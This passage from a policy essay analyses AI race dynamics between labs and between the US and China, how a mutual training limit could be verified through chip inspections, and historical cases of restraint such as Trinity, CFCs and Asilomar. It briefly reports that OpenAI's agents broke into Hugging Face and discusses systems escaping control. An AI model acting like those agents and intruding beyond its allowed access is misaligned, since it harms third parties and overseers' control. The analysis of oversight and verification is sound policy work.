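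Yet the six decisions count against a cruder version of the ladder argument, in which competition leaves companies no room for caution. OpenAI withheld a flagship model just before its annual developers' conference, and Anthropic gave up months of a lead it valued. No law compelled either company to do so, and no agreement bound their rivals. But several of the six decisions came only after a visible failure. If the threshold is hidden, the most important pause would have to come before any such failure.

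Both companies say they would stop under some conditions. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely, and OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. The events of 2026 can't show whether they would keep those promises, because neither company believes it has reached that point. Until then, a developer that will eventually stop may behave the same way as one that never will. Outsiders could tell the two apart if developers accepted in advance a limit that outsiders could measure.

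## Whether the United States and China are racing

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, describes a broader version of Amodei's worry that authoritarian states would continue if others stopped. He sees a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if people can invent a technology, somebody eventually will, so an indefinite pause isn't practical. In American debates, people usually expect China to be the one that continues.

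One country's restraint is pointless only if the other would keep going, could reach the dangerous level by itself, and would get there just as soon even if its rival held back. The Chinese government's intentions matter for whether China would keep going, but they don't settle how far or how fast it would get.

### What the American government wants

President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown the day after Amodei's first essay on pacing. He said the United States was leading and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). He repeated the line in November with "SI" in place of "AI". His administration now calls all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", so a promise to win at SI doesn't show that it is trying to build a system that surpasses people at everything.

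Trump and his officials give economic and military reasons for staying ahead. The economic reason is the reward motive. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump would accept reasonable regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". The article appeared in The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly opposed to the Chinese Communist Party. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay at the frontier to defend the country against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Frudd also reports that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, has announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

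Some US officials describe limited aims that do not require superintelligence. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said on 1 December that the United States wanted "strategic stability" and a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific, not the "strangulation" of China. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) notes that he spoke shortly before another summit, when an official would be unlikely to announce a plan for domination.

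At home, the US government has so far preferred supervision that lets companies set the pace of development. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

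At least by the president's own account, American policy meets the definition of a race. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he has long argued that regulation would hinder American companies and help China lead. It is harder to tell how much he would regulate if China held back, because the trillions of dollars would still be at stake.

### What the Chinese government wants

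China's State Council aimed in its 2017 *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 are mostly about spreading the technology through industry, science and public services, with targets of more than 70% adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A cheap model that works in every factory would serve those targets better than a single superintelligent one.

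Chinese spending also looks modest beside American spending. In February 2025 the technology company Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about 53 billion dollars) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is about 18 billion dollars a year, while the four large American companies plan to spend an average of 181 billion each in 2026. This comparison leaves out Chinese state funds and the increase Alibaba later announced, so it doesn't show how much China is spending in total.

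Beijing has been willing to make companies give up products. Since 2023, it has required developers to pass a security assessment if their public chatbots could influence opinion. In July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba were preparing to disable custom humanlike agents before new rules took effect, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*. These rules mainly protect political control and consumers, so they are only indirect evidence that the government would stop a company from building a dangerous system.

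The armed forces have their own reasons to want better AI. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, said the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. That requires fast, reliable systems, but they need not be generally more capable than people.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than the official plans. DeepSeek describes AGI as its goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called artificial superintelligence the ultimate aim. In both countries, companies rather than governments build the frontier models, so the companies' aims matter too. A Chinese company could approach a dangerous threshold while officials were still focused on using AI in factories.

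China's reaction to Amodei's essay is weak evidence of whether it would accept a slowdown on other terms. Amodei had called a Chinese lead a "grave danger" and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips. China's foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". A government that wanted a mutual slowdown would probably also have objected to a plan that kept it behind. Xi Jinping called for cooperation on AI safety at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). He risks little by doing so, because the call doesn't commit China to any limit.

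### How far Chinese models trail

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI models depend heavily on the measure. Stanford University's *AI Index 2025* used ratings from a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined many tests into a single index. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

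More recent scores still show a clear gap. In September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi said its newest model scored 46 on Artificial Analysis's index, ahead of other openly released models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 that month. A difference in scores doesn't convert directly into a lead in months, and Chinese companies may have stronger models they haven't released.

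People can cite real evidence for quite different claims about the gap between American and Chinese models. The Korea Times reports that Chinese models are by some measures as capable as American ones. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the West's position. The gap looks small when people vote on answers to everyday questions, because many models now answer such questions well. Broader tests are more relevant to who would reach a dangerous level of capability first.

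If the leader stops, a rival L months behind catches up in L/r months, where r is the rival's pace as a fraction of the leader's pace over the same ground. Taking Epoch AI's average of seven months as the lead, the rival would catch up in seven months at the leader's pace (r = 1) and in 14 months at half that pace. Until then, nobody advances the frontier, so the pause delays more dangerous systems even though the rival never stops. After that, the leader has to resume, accept second place, or have an agreement.

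A joint American pause of seven months would be shorter than Amodei wants, but several times longer than Anthropic's delay of pretraining. A single American company couldn't pause for the full seven months, because its closest rivals are other American companies. In the short run, those rivals restrict its choices more than China does.

The rival may also slow down when the leader does. In September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. If Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation, r would fall during an American pause, because Chinese developers would have no better answers to copy. The agencies had a reason to stress Chinese copying, but if they are right, American progress also speeds up the Chinese progress that Americans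 cite as their reason to hurry.

The lead could disappear much faster if someone stole a frontier model's weights. But public scores may understate the lead, since Anthropic held Mythos back for months. A government planning a pause would need to know about unreleased models on both sides.

### Chip controls

American export controls are meant to lengthen the lead by restricting which chips Chinese developers can use. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that China's own chips were "probably many years behind". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s. Bessent favours a hard line on China, so his estimate is not neutral.

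Companies can also rent computing power abroad. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules on chip sales to third countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a news aggregator's summary, reports that exporters now need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

The chip trade is one test of how much each government thinks is at stake. If American officials were sure that the first superintelligence would decide everything, they would be unlikely to sell China chips that help to train one. Yet Trump is willing to sell older chips, has put off some tougher limits, and has suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years. He argues that China will make its own chips if Americans don't sell them. This is a serious argument, since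 lost sales could speed up Chinese manufacturing, but he is treating AI as a long commercial contest in which there will still be time to sell.

The small number of H200 orders is also evidence, though weak, that China's government isn't trying to reach superintelligence first. A government with that aim would presumably buy the best chips available while it developed its own, but Chinese developers may have found it easier to rent better ones abroad.

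The export controls make it easier for the United States to pause alone, but they also make a joint pause with China harder to arrange. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says that China needs to stop "this spiral of additional export controls". Relaxing some controls in return for inspections could make an agreement more attractive to Beijing, but it would also reduce the American lead.

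### Can talk of a race create one?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies technological risks at the University of Cambridge, disputes that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that evidence of a Chinese national effort to build it first is weak, and that repeatedly claiming there is one could help bring it about. Chinese officials who hear Americans say that the winner will dominate have a reason to compete, and if they do, the Americans will seem to have been right about the race.

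In the earlier trust dilemma, an 11% chance that the rival was racing was enough to start a race. If speeches raised Chinese officials' estimate of the chance that the Americans were racing from 5% to 15%, they would switch from waiting to racing, even if nothing else had changed.

Events in 2026 are consistent with this account but don't prove it. On the day Amodei's essay was published, a senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder other countries' innovation. Each government now cites the other's behaviour to justify its own. But Beijing was reacting to chip controls as well as to talk of a race, and the two countries would disagree over Taiwan and trade even if nobody had mentioned one. To isolate the effect of the talk, a historian would need records of what Chinese leaders planned before and after they heard it.

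Critics of Ó hÉigeartaigh's view can reply that capability and intent change quickly. Data centres built for ordinary business can also train frontier models, and a government can change its aims without announcing it. Trump rejected a slowdown in September and announced "joint guardrails" with Xi in November. If Beijing made a comparable shift towards racing, a seven-month lead would leave little time to notice and respond.

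This reply is a good reason to watch for a Chinese crash programme, but it doesn't show that one exists. Preparing for one also carries a risk, because the Chinese government may be unable to distinguish an American effort to stay safely ahead from a bid for domination. Inspectors who could tell the difference would therefore be useful even if both governments were honest about their present aims.

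### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the Americans sent mainly technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, while Washington saw them largely as a way to manage specific risks. Later that year, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that the Geneva talks lapsed when the American administration changed.

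Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start talks again, and officials held a first exchange before Xi's visit to Washington in September. The two governments' statements after the visit are nearly identical in substance. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the State Council an "AI Dialogue". Both statements provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits, another exchange in or by November, and a channel for reporting incidents.

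The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, though it doesn't restrict development. Suppose that in July OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead of Hugging Face. Officials in Beijing might have mistaken the accident for an attack, and the two governments had no dedicated way to report such accidents to each other. The channel could also help persuade builders who doubt the danger. A government embarrasses itself by admitting that its own companies lost control of a system, so the other side has some reason to believe the report. Both benefits depend on governments reporting accidents they would rather hide.

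Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he reported instead that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. VOA found that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They also still have to decide what counts as a major operation.

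The understanding is broader than the one on nuclear weapons, but it covers only the use of AI. A country could keep a person in every chain of command and still build a system that escapes its control. Liao also has a narrower worry that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

Trump's "joint guardrails" might eventually go further, but KJZZ reports that nobody has said what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. At the summit Trump also opposed "any form of globalist regulation". An agreement between the two governments would be compatible with that position, and they govern nearly all the leading developers. By early December the two countries had agreed to keep talking, and their leaders were due to meet again in Miami that month, but they had not announced any limit on what either may build.

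Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the two countries should cooperate on practical matters while they compete. Their military contacts support her argument, since officers from both countries met twice in November to discuss crises and unsafe encounters even though their governments disagree about the regional balance of power. But the governments have much less to give up in such talks than in a limit on AI, because neither country gains from a collision at sea.

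### What a mutual limit would have to verify

If the two governments agreed to limit the training of more capable models, each would need to check at least:

- how many advanced chips the other controls, including those it rents abroad
- whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one for customers
- how much computing power each large training run has used
- whether a developer is using an unreleased model to build its successor.

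Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much electricity, but an outside observer can't tell what the chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the weights it is working on, and the developer keeps a record of every large training run. Inspectors examine a sample of chips and compare the fingerprints with the records. A fingerprint that matches no record points to a hidden run. Inspectors also repeat short stretches of training to confirm that the declared data and program produce the declared weights.

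Inspectors verifying an agreement would need a list of all the advanced chips and confidence that nobody had tampered with them. Such a list is feasible today because a few companies make most of these chips. The more chips China makes for itself, the less the United States could rely on those companies' sales records. If export controls push China to replace foreign chips sooner, they may weaken one of the best tools for verifying an agreement.

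Limits on missiles are easier to verify than limits on AI. New START, the American–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. A missile has a recognisable purpose, and building another takes time. But the same chips can serve customers one day and train a forbidden model the next, and a finished model can be copied in hours. Openly released models, which many Chinese companies favour, are even harder to control, because nobody can count or recall the copies after release.

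Unlike a limit on warheads, a limit on computing power also becomes obsolete as methods improve. Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁷ calculations. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second and does useful work 40% of the time, 100,000 chips could complete such a run in about 290 days. A hidden store of 10,000 would need nearly eight years, so inspectors could miss a fairly large number of chips without much harm. But if better methods halve the computing power needed for the same capability every year, then three years later the hidden store could train an equally capable model in about a year. The treaty's limit would therefore have to fall over time.

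Hiding ten extra warheads makes little difference when each side has more than a thousand, but one hidden training run could matter far more if it produced a system past the fatal threshold. Inspection still need not be perfect, because in the trust dilemma each side needs to be only about 89% sure that the other isn't cheating. Suppose a government starts with a 30% suspicion that its rival is cheating, and inspectors never raise false alarms. If they catch 80% of cheats, a clean report lowers the suspicion to about 8%, and waiting becomes the better choice. If they catch only half, the suspicion falls only to about 18%, and the government races. Inspectors would have to catch about 71% of cheats for a clean report to make waiting the better choice. Nobody has yet measured how many hidden training runs a real inspection system would find. China has also never accepted numerical limits on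 its nuclear weapons, so the two countries have no treaty inspections of such limits to build on.

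## Earlier technologies with large gains and an unclear danger

People have previously had to decide whether to pursue a valuable technology whose danger they could not measure. The six cases below differ in what people stood to gain, how uncertain the danger was, who could have stopped, and what they did.

| Case | Gains | Danger at the time | Who could stop | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
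| Igniting the atmosphere, 1942–45 | A weapon that might decide a war | Unknown at first, then calculated to be negligible | A few scientists and officials | The test went ahead |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | A hydrogen bomb that aircraft could carry | An error nobody suspected | The American government | A yield 2.5 times the prediction, then more tests |
| Leaded petrol, 1923–2021 | Better engines and a patented product | Lead was a known poison, but the harm from low doses was disputed | Health officials in each country | Decades of sales after the first warnings |
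| Ozone-depleting chemicals, from 1974 | Safe refrigerants and spray cans | A plausible theory, later confirmed | A few producers and their governments | A treaty ended nearly all production |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | New research, and later medicines | Mostly guesswork | A small group of biologists and their funders | A pause, then work under safety rules |
| Human reproductive cloning, from 1997 | Few | Clear from failures in animals | Scientists, doctors and governments | No confirmed birth |

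### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The heat from that fusion would make more nuclei fuse, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders. Compton recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind (Polborn 2025, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*).

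Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, soon became convinced that the reaction could not sustain itself. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave the argument in a secret report in August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release at each temperature with the energy that electrons in the hot air would radiate away. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three deliberately overestimated the rate. They also assumed that every fusion would release about as much energy as the most dangerous likely reaction.

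Even on those assumptions, the air lost energy faster than it gained it. The margin was narrowest at more than 100 billion degrees, where losses were still about 1.6 times the gains. That is over a thousand times hotter than the centre of an atomic explosion. A bomb would also have had to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to this temperature, because in a smaller ball the particles released by fusion would escape before passing on their energy. The first bomb, tested at the Trinity site in New Mexico in July 1945, released roughly a hundred-millionth of the energy required.

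Konopinski, Marvin and Teller nevertheless ended by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Teller had told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the first test had carried more risk than a hydrogen bomb would, because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from known facts. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that no nuclear explosion could ignite the Earth's air or oceans. The oceans would burn only if they contained twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and were set off by a bomb of 20 million megatons.

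The best-known figure for the risk Compton would accept comes from his 1959 interview with the writer Pearl Buck. According to Nautilus, he decided that the project should continue only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives his figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a risk of three in a million means about 7,000 expected deaths, roughly as many as the Second World War caused every five or six hours. The low end of Dario Amodei's range for an AI catastrophe, 10%, is more than 30,000 times higher than three in a million.

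Neither version of Compton's figure deserves much trust. According to Time, Bethe told a Senate committee soon after the war that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". But in 1976 he insisted that it was impossible and had never been a matter of probability. Polborn objects to the figure's precision because a given model of the explosion predicts either ignition or no ignition, so the uncertainty is about whether the physicists had chosen the right model. He suggests that a realistic estimate might have been about 1%. His objection is sound, but 1% seems too high, because the conclusion that ignition would not happen would have held despite very large errors in the assumptions.

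The Trinity test went ahead mainly because physicists had calculated that it would not ignite the atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that they had already ruled this out by the time Fermi jokingly took bets on it at the test. Rivalry explains less than people often suppose. Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942, largely for logistical reasons, and it surrendered ten weeks before the test. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in late 1944 because he no longer saw a German bomb to deter, but almost all his colleagues stayed. By then the project had its own momentum. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) estimates that at its peak it employed one in every thousand Americans. The United States was also still at war with Japan.

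The scientists investigated the danger and had good grounds for dismissing it, so the episode is a poor example of people risking the world for a large gain. It better illustrates a small group deciding for everyone. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, later found no evidence that the scientists had raised the question with the country's civilian leaders.

### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. The lithium in the bomb's fuel was a mix of lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers knew neutrons would turn the lithium-6 into tritium, which fuses easily, but expected the lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium, to contribute almost nothing. In the explosion, fast neutrons split the lithium-7 too, producing more tritium and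 more neutrons.

Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September. The United States resumed the test series less than a month after the explosion, and the next bomb also yielded far more than its designers had predicted. Public alarm over fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. But the signatories continued testing underground, which let them keep the military gains.

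Polborn cites the lithium error as evidence that bomb designers often chose the wrong model. A mistake of that size would more than cancel the narrowest margin in the ignition calculation, 1.6, but it would hardly affect the shortfall in energy. Castle Bravo's designers also wanted the most accurate prediction they could make, while Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, in the ignition calculation, chose the assumption that favored disaster wherever they were in doubt. For AI, a developer's best estimate of what the next model can do resembles the Castle Bravo prediction, and nobody has yet produced a worst-case bound comparable to the ignition calculation.

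### Leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered in 1921 that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died and dozens fell ill at a New Jersey refinery that made the additive, and the manufacturer suspended sales the following spring. At a government conference in May 1925, Yandell Henderson of Yale warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. An official committee then studied about 250 men and found no good grounds for a ban, but said longer exposure might still prove harmful. Sales resumed in 1926.

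The government left most of the follow-up research to scientists paid by the industry. For four decades they argued that the body coped with small amounts of lead and that critics had to prove otherwise. Ethanol also prevented knocking, but General Motors could not patent it. American regulators began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to meet new pollution limits. Average blood lead levels in the United States fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, 96 years after Henderson's warning.

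Midgley also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in 1928. They were safer than the gases they replaced, which could poison people or catch fire. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight releases chlorine that destroys ozone, the gas that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but producers disputed the theory, and world output later rose again. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third.

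In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet confirmed that CFCs caused the ozone loss over Antarctica. Six months later DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs, and governments soon agreed to phase them out completely. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the protocol.

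The Montreal Protocol succeeded largely because governments and producers could afford to comply. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company expected to sell substitutes. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $1.3 trillion even if no other country took part, so the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma. The treaty gave reluctant countries a reason to join by restricting their trade in CFCs with members, and from 1990 richer members helped poorer ones pay for the change.

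AI companies would find the same sacrifice much harder. Anthropic depends on its newest models for most of its revenue, and no company has a substitute that offers most of the gains of a more capable model without its dangers. Lead is the closer parallel, because people kept profiting from it while scientists argued over harm spread thinly across the public. But lead never posed a risk of human extinction, and executives at lead companies could reasonably expect to escape most of the harm.

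### Researchers who held back

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer certain kinds of experiment, and as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

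About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They recommended resuming most of the work, with precautions that increased with the estimated danger, and continuing to defer the riskiest experiments. In 1976 the American government turned these recommendations into binding rules for the researchers it funded, and it relaxed the rules a few years later when the feared accidents did not happen. Regulators approved insulin from modified bacteria in 1982, so the pause of about seven months had delayed the gains but not prevented them.

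Berg and his colleagues had advantages that AI developers lack. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most of those laboratories depended on public money, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, published in September 2026, argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Berg himself wrote in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field, it is too late for this kind of agreement. His claim is probably too strong, given the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, but those companies decided separately and soon resumed.

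Scientific rivals can also refuse requests for secrecy. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie to keep their work on nuclear chain reactions secret. According to Ord, Joliot-Curie's team published in March and April, and German officials held a secret meeting on fission a week after the second paper. Szilard and his allies later had more success with journals. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes their scheme, in which an editor could record who had made a discovery first and withhold the details, so that a scientist could keep a discovery secret and still get credit for it.

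Human reproductive cloning became a practical question in February 1997, when Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the only success in 277 attempts. Within days, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and asked private laboratories not to attempt it. Dozens of countries have since banned it, although the United Nations could agree only on a non-binding declaration in 2005. Chinese scientists produced cloned monkeys two decades after Dolly, so technical difficulty alone may not explain why nobody has credibly reported a cloned person.

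Grace considers cloning and genetic modification of humans notable because countries held back without an explicit agreement, even though the technologies might have made them more competitive. But the competitive gain was doubtful. A government that cloned its best scientists would have waited more than twenty years to learn whether the clones were good scientists, and cloning offers infertile couples little that other treatments don't. Doctors who tried either technology would also have risked a child's health and their own careers, and He Jiankui, who edited the genes of babies in China, went to prison.

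### Were the gains comparable with those from AI?

Grace argues that people overestimate how strongly economic incentives drive technology. She lists valuable technologies that people slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and much medical research. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Progress can be slow even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

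Her colleagues at AI Impacts have estimated what people gave up in three cases, which AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists:

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements |
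| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test Covid-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards get blamed for harm but not for delay |

The largest of these sums exceed the combined capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026. But most of the benefits would have gone to the public. A company that speeds up a vaccine by a month doesn't collect the value of the lives it saves, whereas an AI company charges for each use of its model. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives this as the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation. It also predicts that AI companies will capture more of the value they create than builders of nuclear plants or geoengineering projects could.

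Geoengineering comes closest to answering the objection. The leading method would spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, and AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at 1 to 10 billion dollars a year. A large country would gain at least tens of billions a year by mid-century, so its gains could exceed the cost even if it paid for everything itself. No country has deployed the method. But a government loses little by waiting, because most of the benefit is decades away and the particles would work within months or years. An AI company that waits, by contrast, can lose customers to a rival within weeks.

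Grace also makes an argument that does not depend on the size of the gains. If people understood that a kind of AI would do huge harm to its own creators, they would be no more tempted to build it than to build a useless machine. This applies to builders who accept that the danger is real, but in the lead and CFC cases, producers disputed the danger for years while making money from the product. A builder's judgement is therefore least reliable when the gains are largest.

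### What made restraint succeed

People held back most readily when they had little to lose. DuPont had only a small share of its business at stake, biologists gave up a few months of work, and few people stood to gain from cloning a child. Clear evidence of harm also helped, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient. The biologists paused on suspicion alone, while petrol companies kept selling leaded petrol for half a century after their own workers had died of lead poisoning.

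It mattered more whether someone with no share in the profits had the power to block the technology. The Surgeon General's committee could have recommended a ban on leaded petrol in 1926 but left the burden of proof on the critics. Drug regulators put the burden on the manufacturer, and AI Impacts observes that they get little credit when a product they approve goes well but are blamed when it goes badly. This makes them cautious, which sometimes leads to many deaths. In the United States, safety oversight has raised the cost of building a nuclear plant about tenfold. The federal law that Amodei proposed in November 2026 would give a regulator some of this power over AI by letting it block dangerous models.

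Small professional communities can also restrain research, because each member depends on the others' good opinion, but that restraint can collapse quickly. Climate scientists treated geoengineering as taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. According to AI Impacts, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years. AI is long past the point where disapproval from a few prominent scientists could keep the field small.

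Restrictions on sales have sometimes slowed development as well. Builders of nuclear plants had been learning to cut costs with each plant, but they largely stopped learning when new orders became scarce. AI Impacts doubts that the same would happen with AI, since developers may be able to advance towards dangerous systems with little deployment.

The world could also survive one party's failure in these cases. A country that ignored the Montreal Protocol would have damaged the ozone layer a little more, and one rogue cloner would have harmed one family. In Polborn's model, by contrast, the danger has a hidden threshold, and the least careful player sets the risk for everyone. A player who is more careful than the others loses ground without making anyone safer. So in equilibrium all the players are equally reckless, and the player who most values winning determines how much restraint the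 group can sustain.

In this model, recklessness tends to be worst with two players, because a small advantage is then most likely to change who wins. When all players start level, the gain from taking slightly more risk is proportional to (N − 1)/N² for N players, a factor that falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.16 with five. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, by contrast, more teams usually increase the danger. If a slight lead is almost certain to decide the contest, Polborn's players show no restraint, even when each values victory far less than survival.

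### How far the history can be trusted

The people who collected many of these cases were looking for examples of restraint. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* describes a method that begins with brainstorming and asking around for likely examples. Such a list can refute the claim that people never give up a valuable technology, but it isn't evidence of how often they do. Matthijs Maas, who has surveyed similar cases at the University of Cambridge, rates how well each one applies to AI but calls those ratings subjective. A fairer test would be to list technologies at the time of the first serious warning, before anyone knew the outcome, and then follow them all.

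The record may also be biased the other way. Abandoned technologies leave few products or customers and attract few historians, so people may underestimate how often developers decided not to build something. It can be hard to tell afterwards whether developers stopped out of caution or because the project wasn't working.

Extinction creates a more fundamental problem, because nobody would survive to record it. If 1,000 inhabited planets each took ten gambles, with a 10% risk of extinction each time, about 349 would survive. If the risk were only 0.1%, about 990 would. In both cases, historians on every surviving planet would find that all ten gambles ended safely, so they couldn't infer the risk from that record. Humanity's survival is therefore much weaker evidence that the Trinity test was safe than the physics is. People survive smaller errors and can record them, so Castle Bravo is more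 useful for judging how far experts can trust their predictions.

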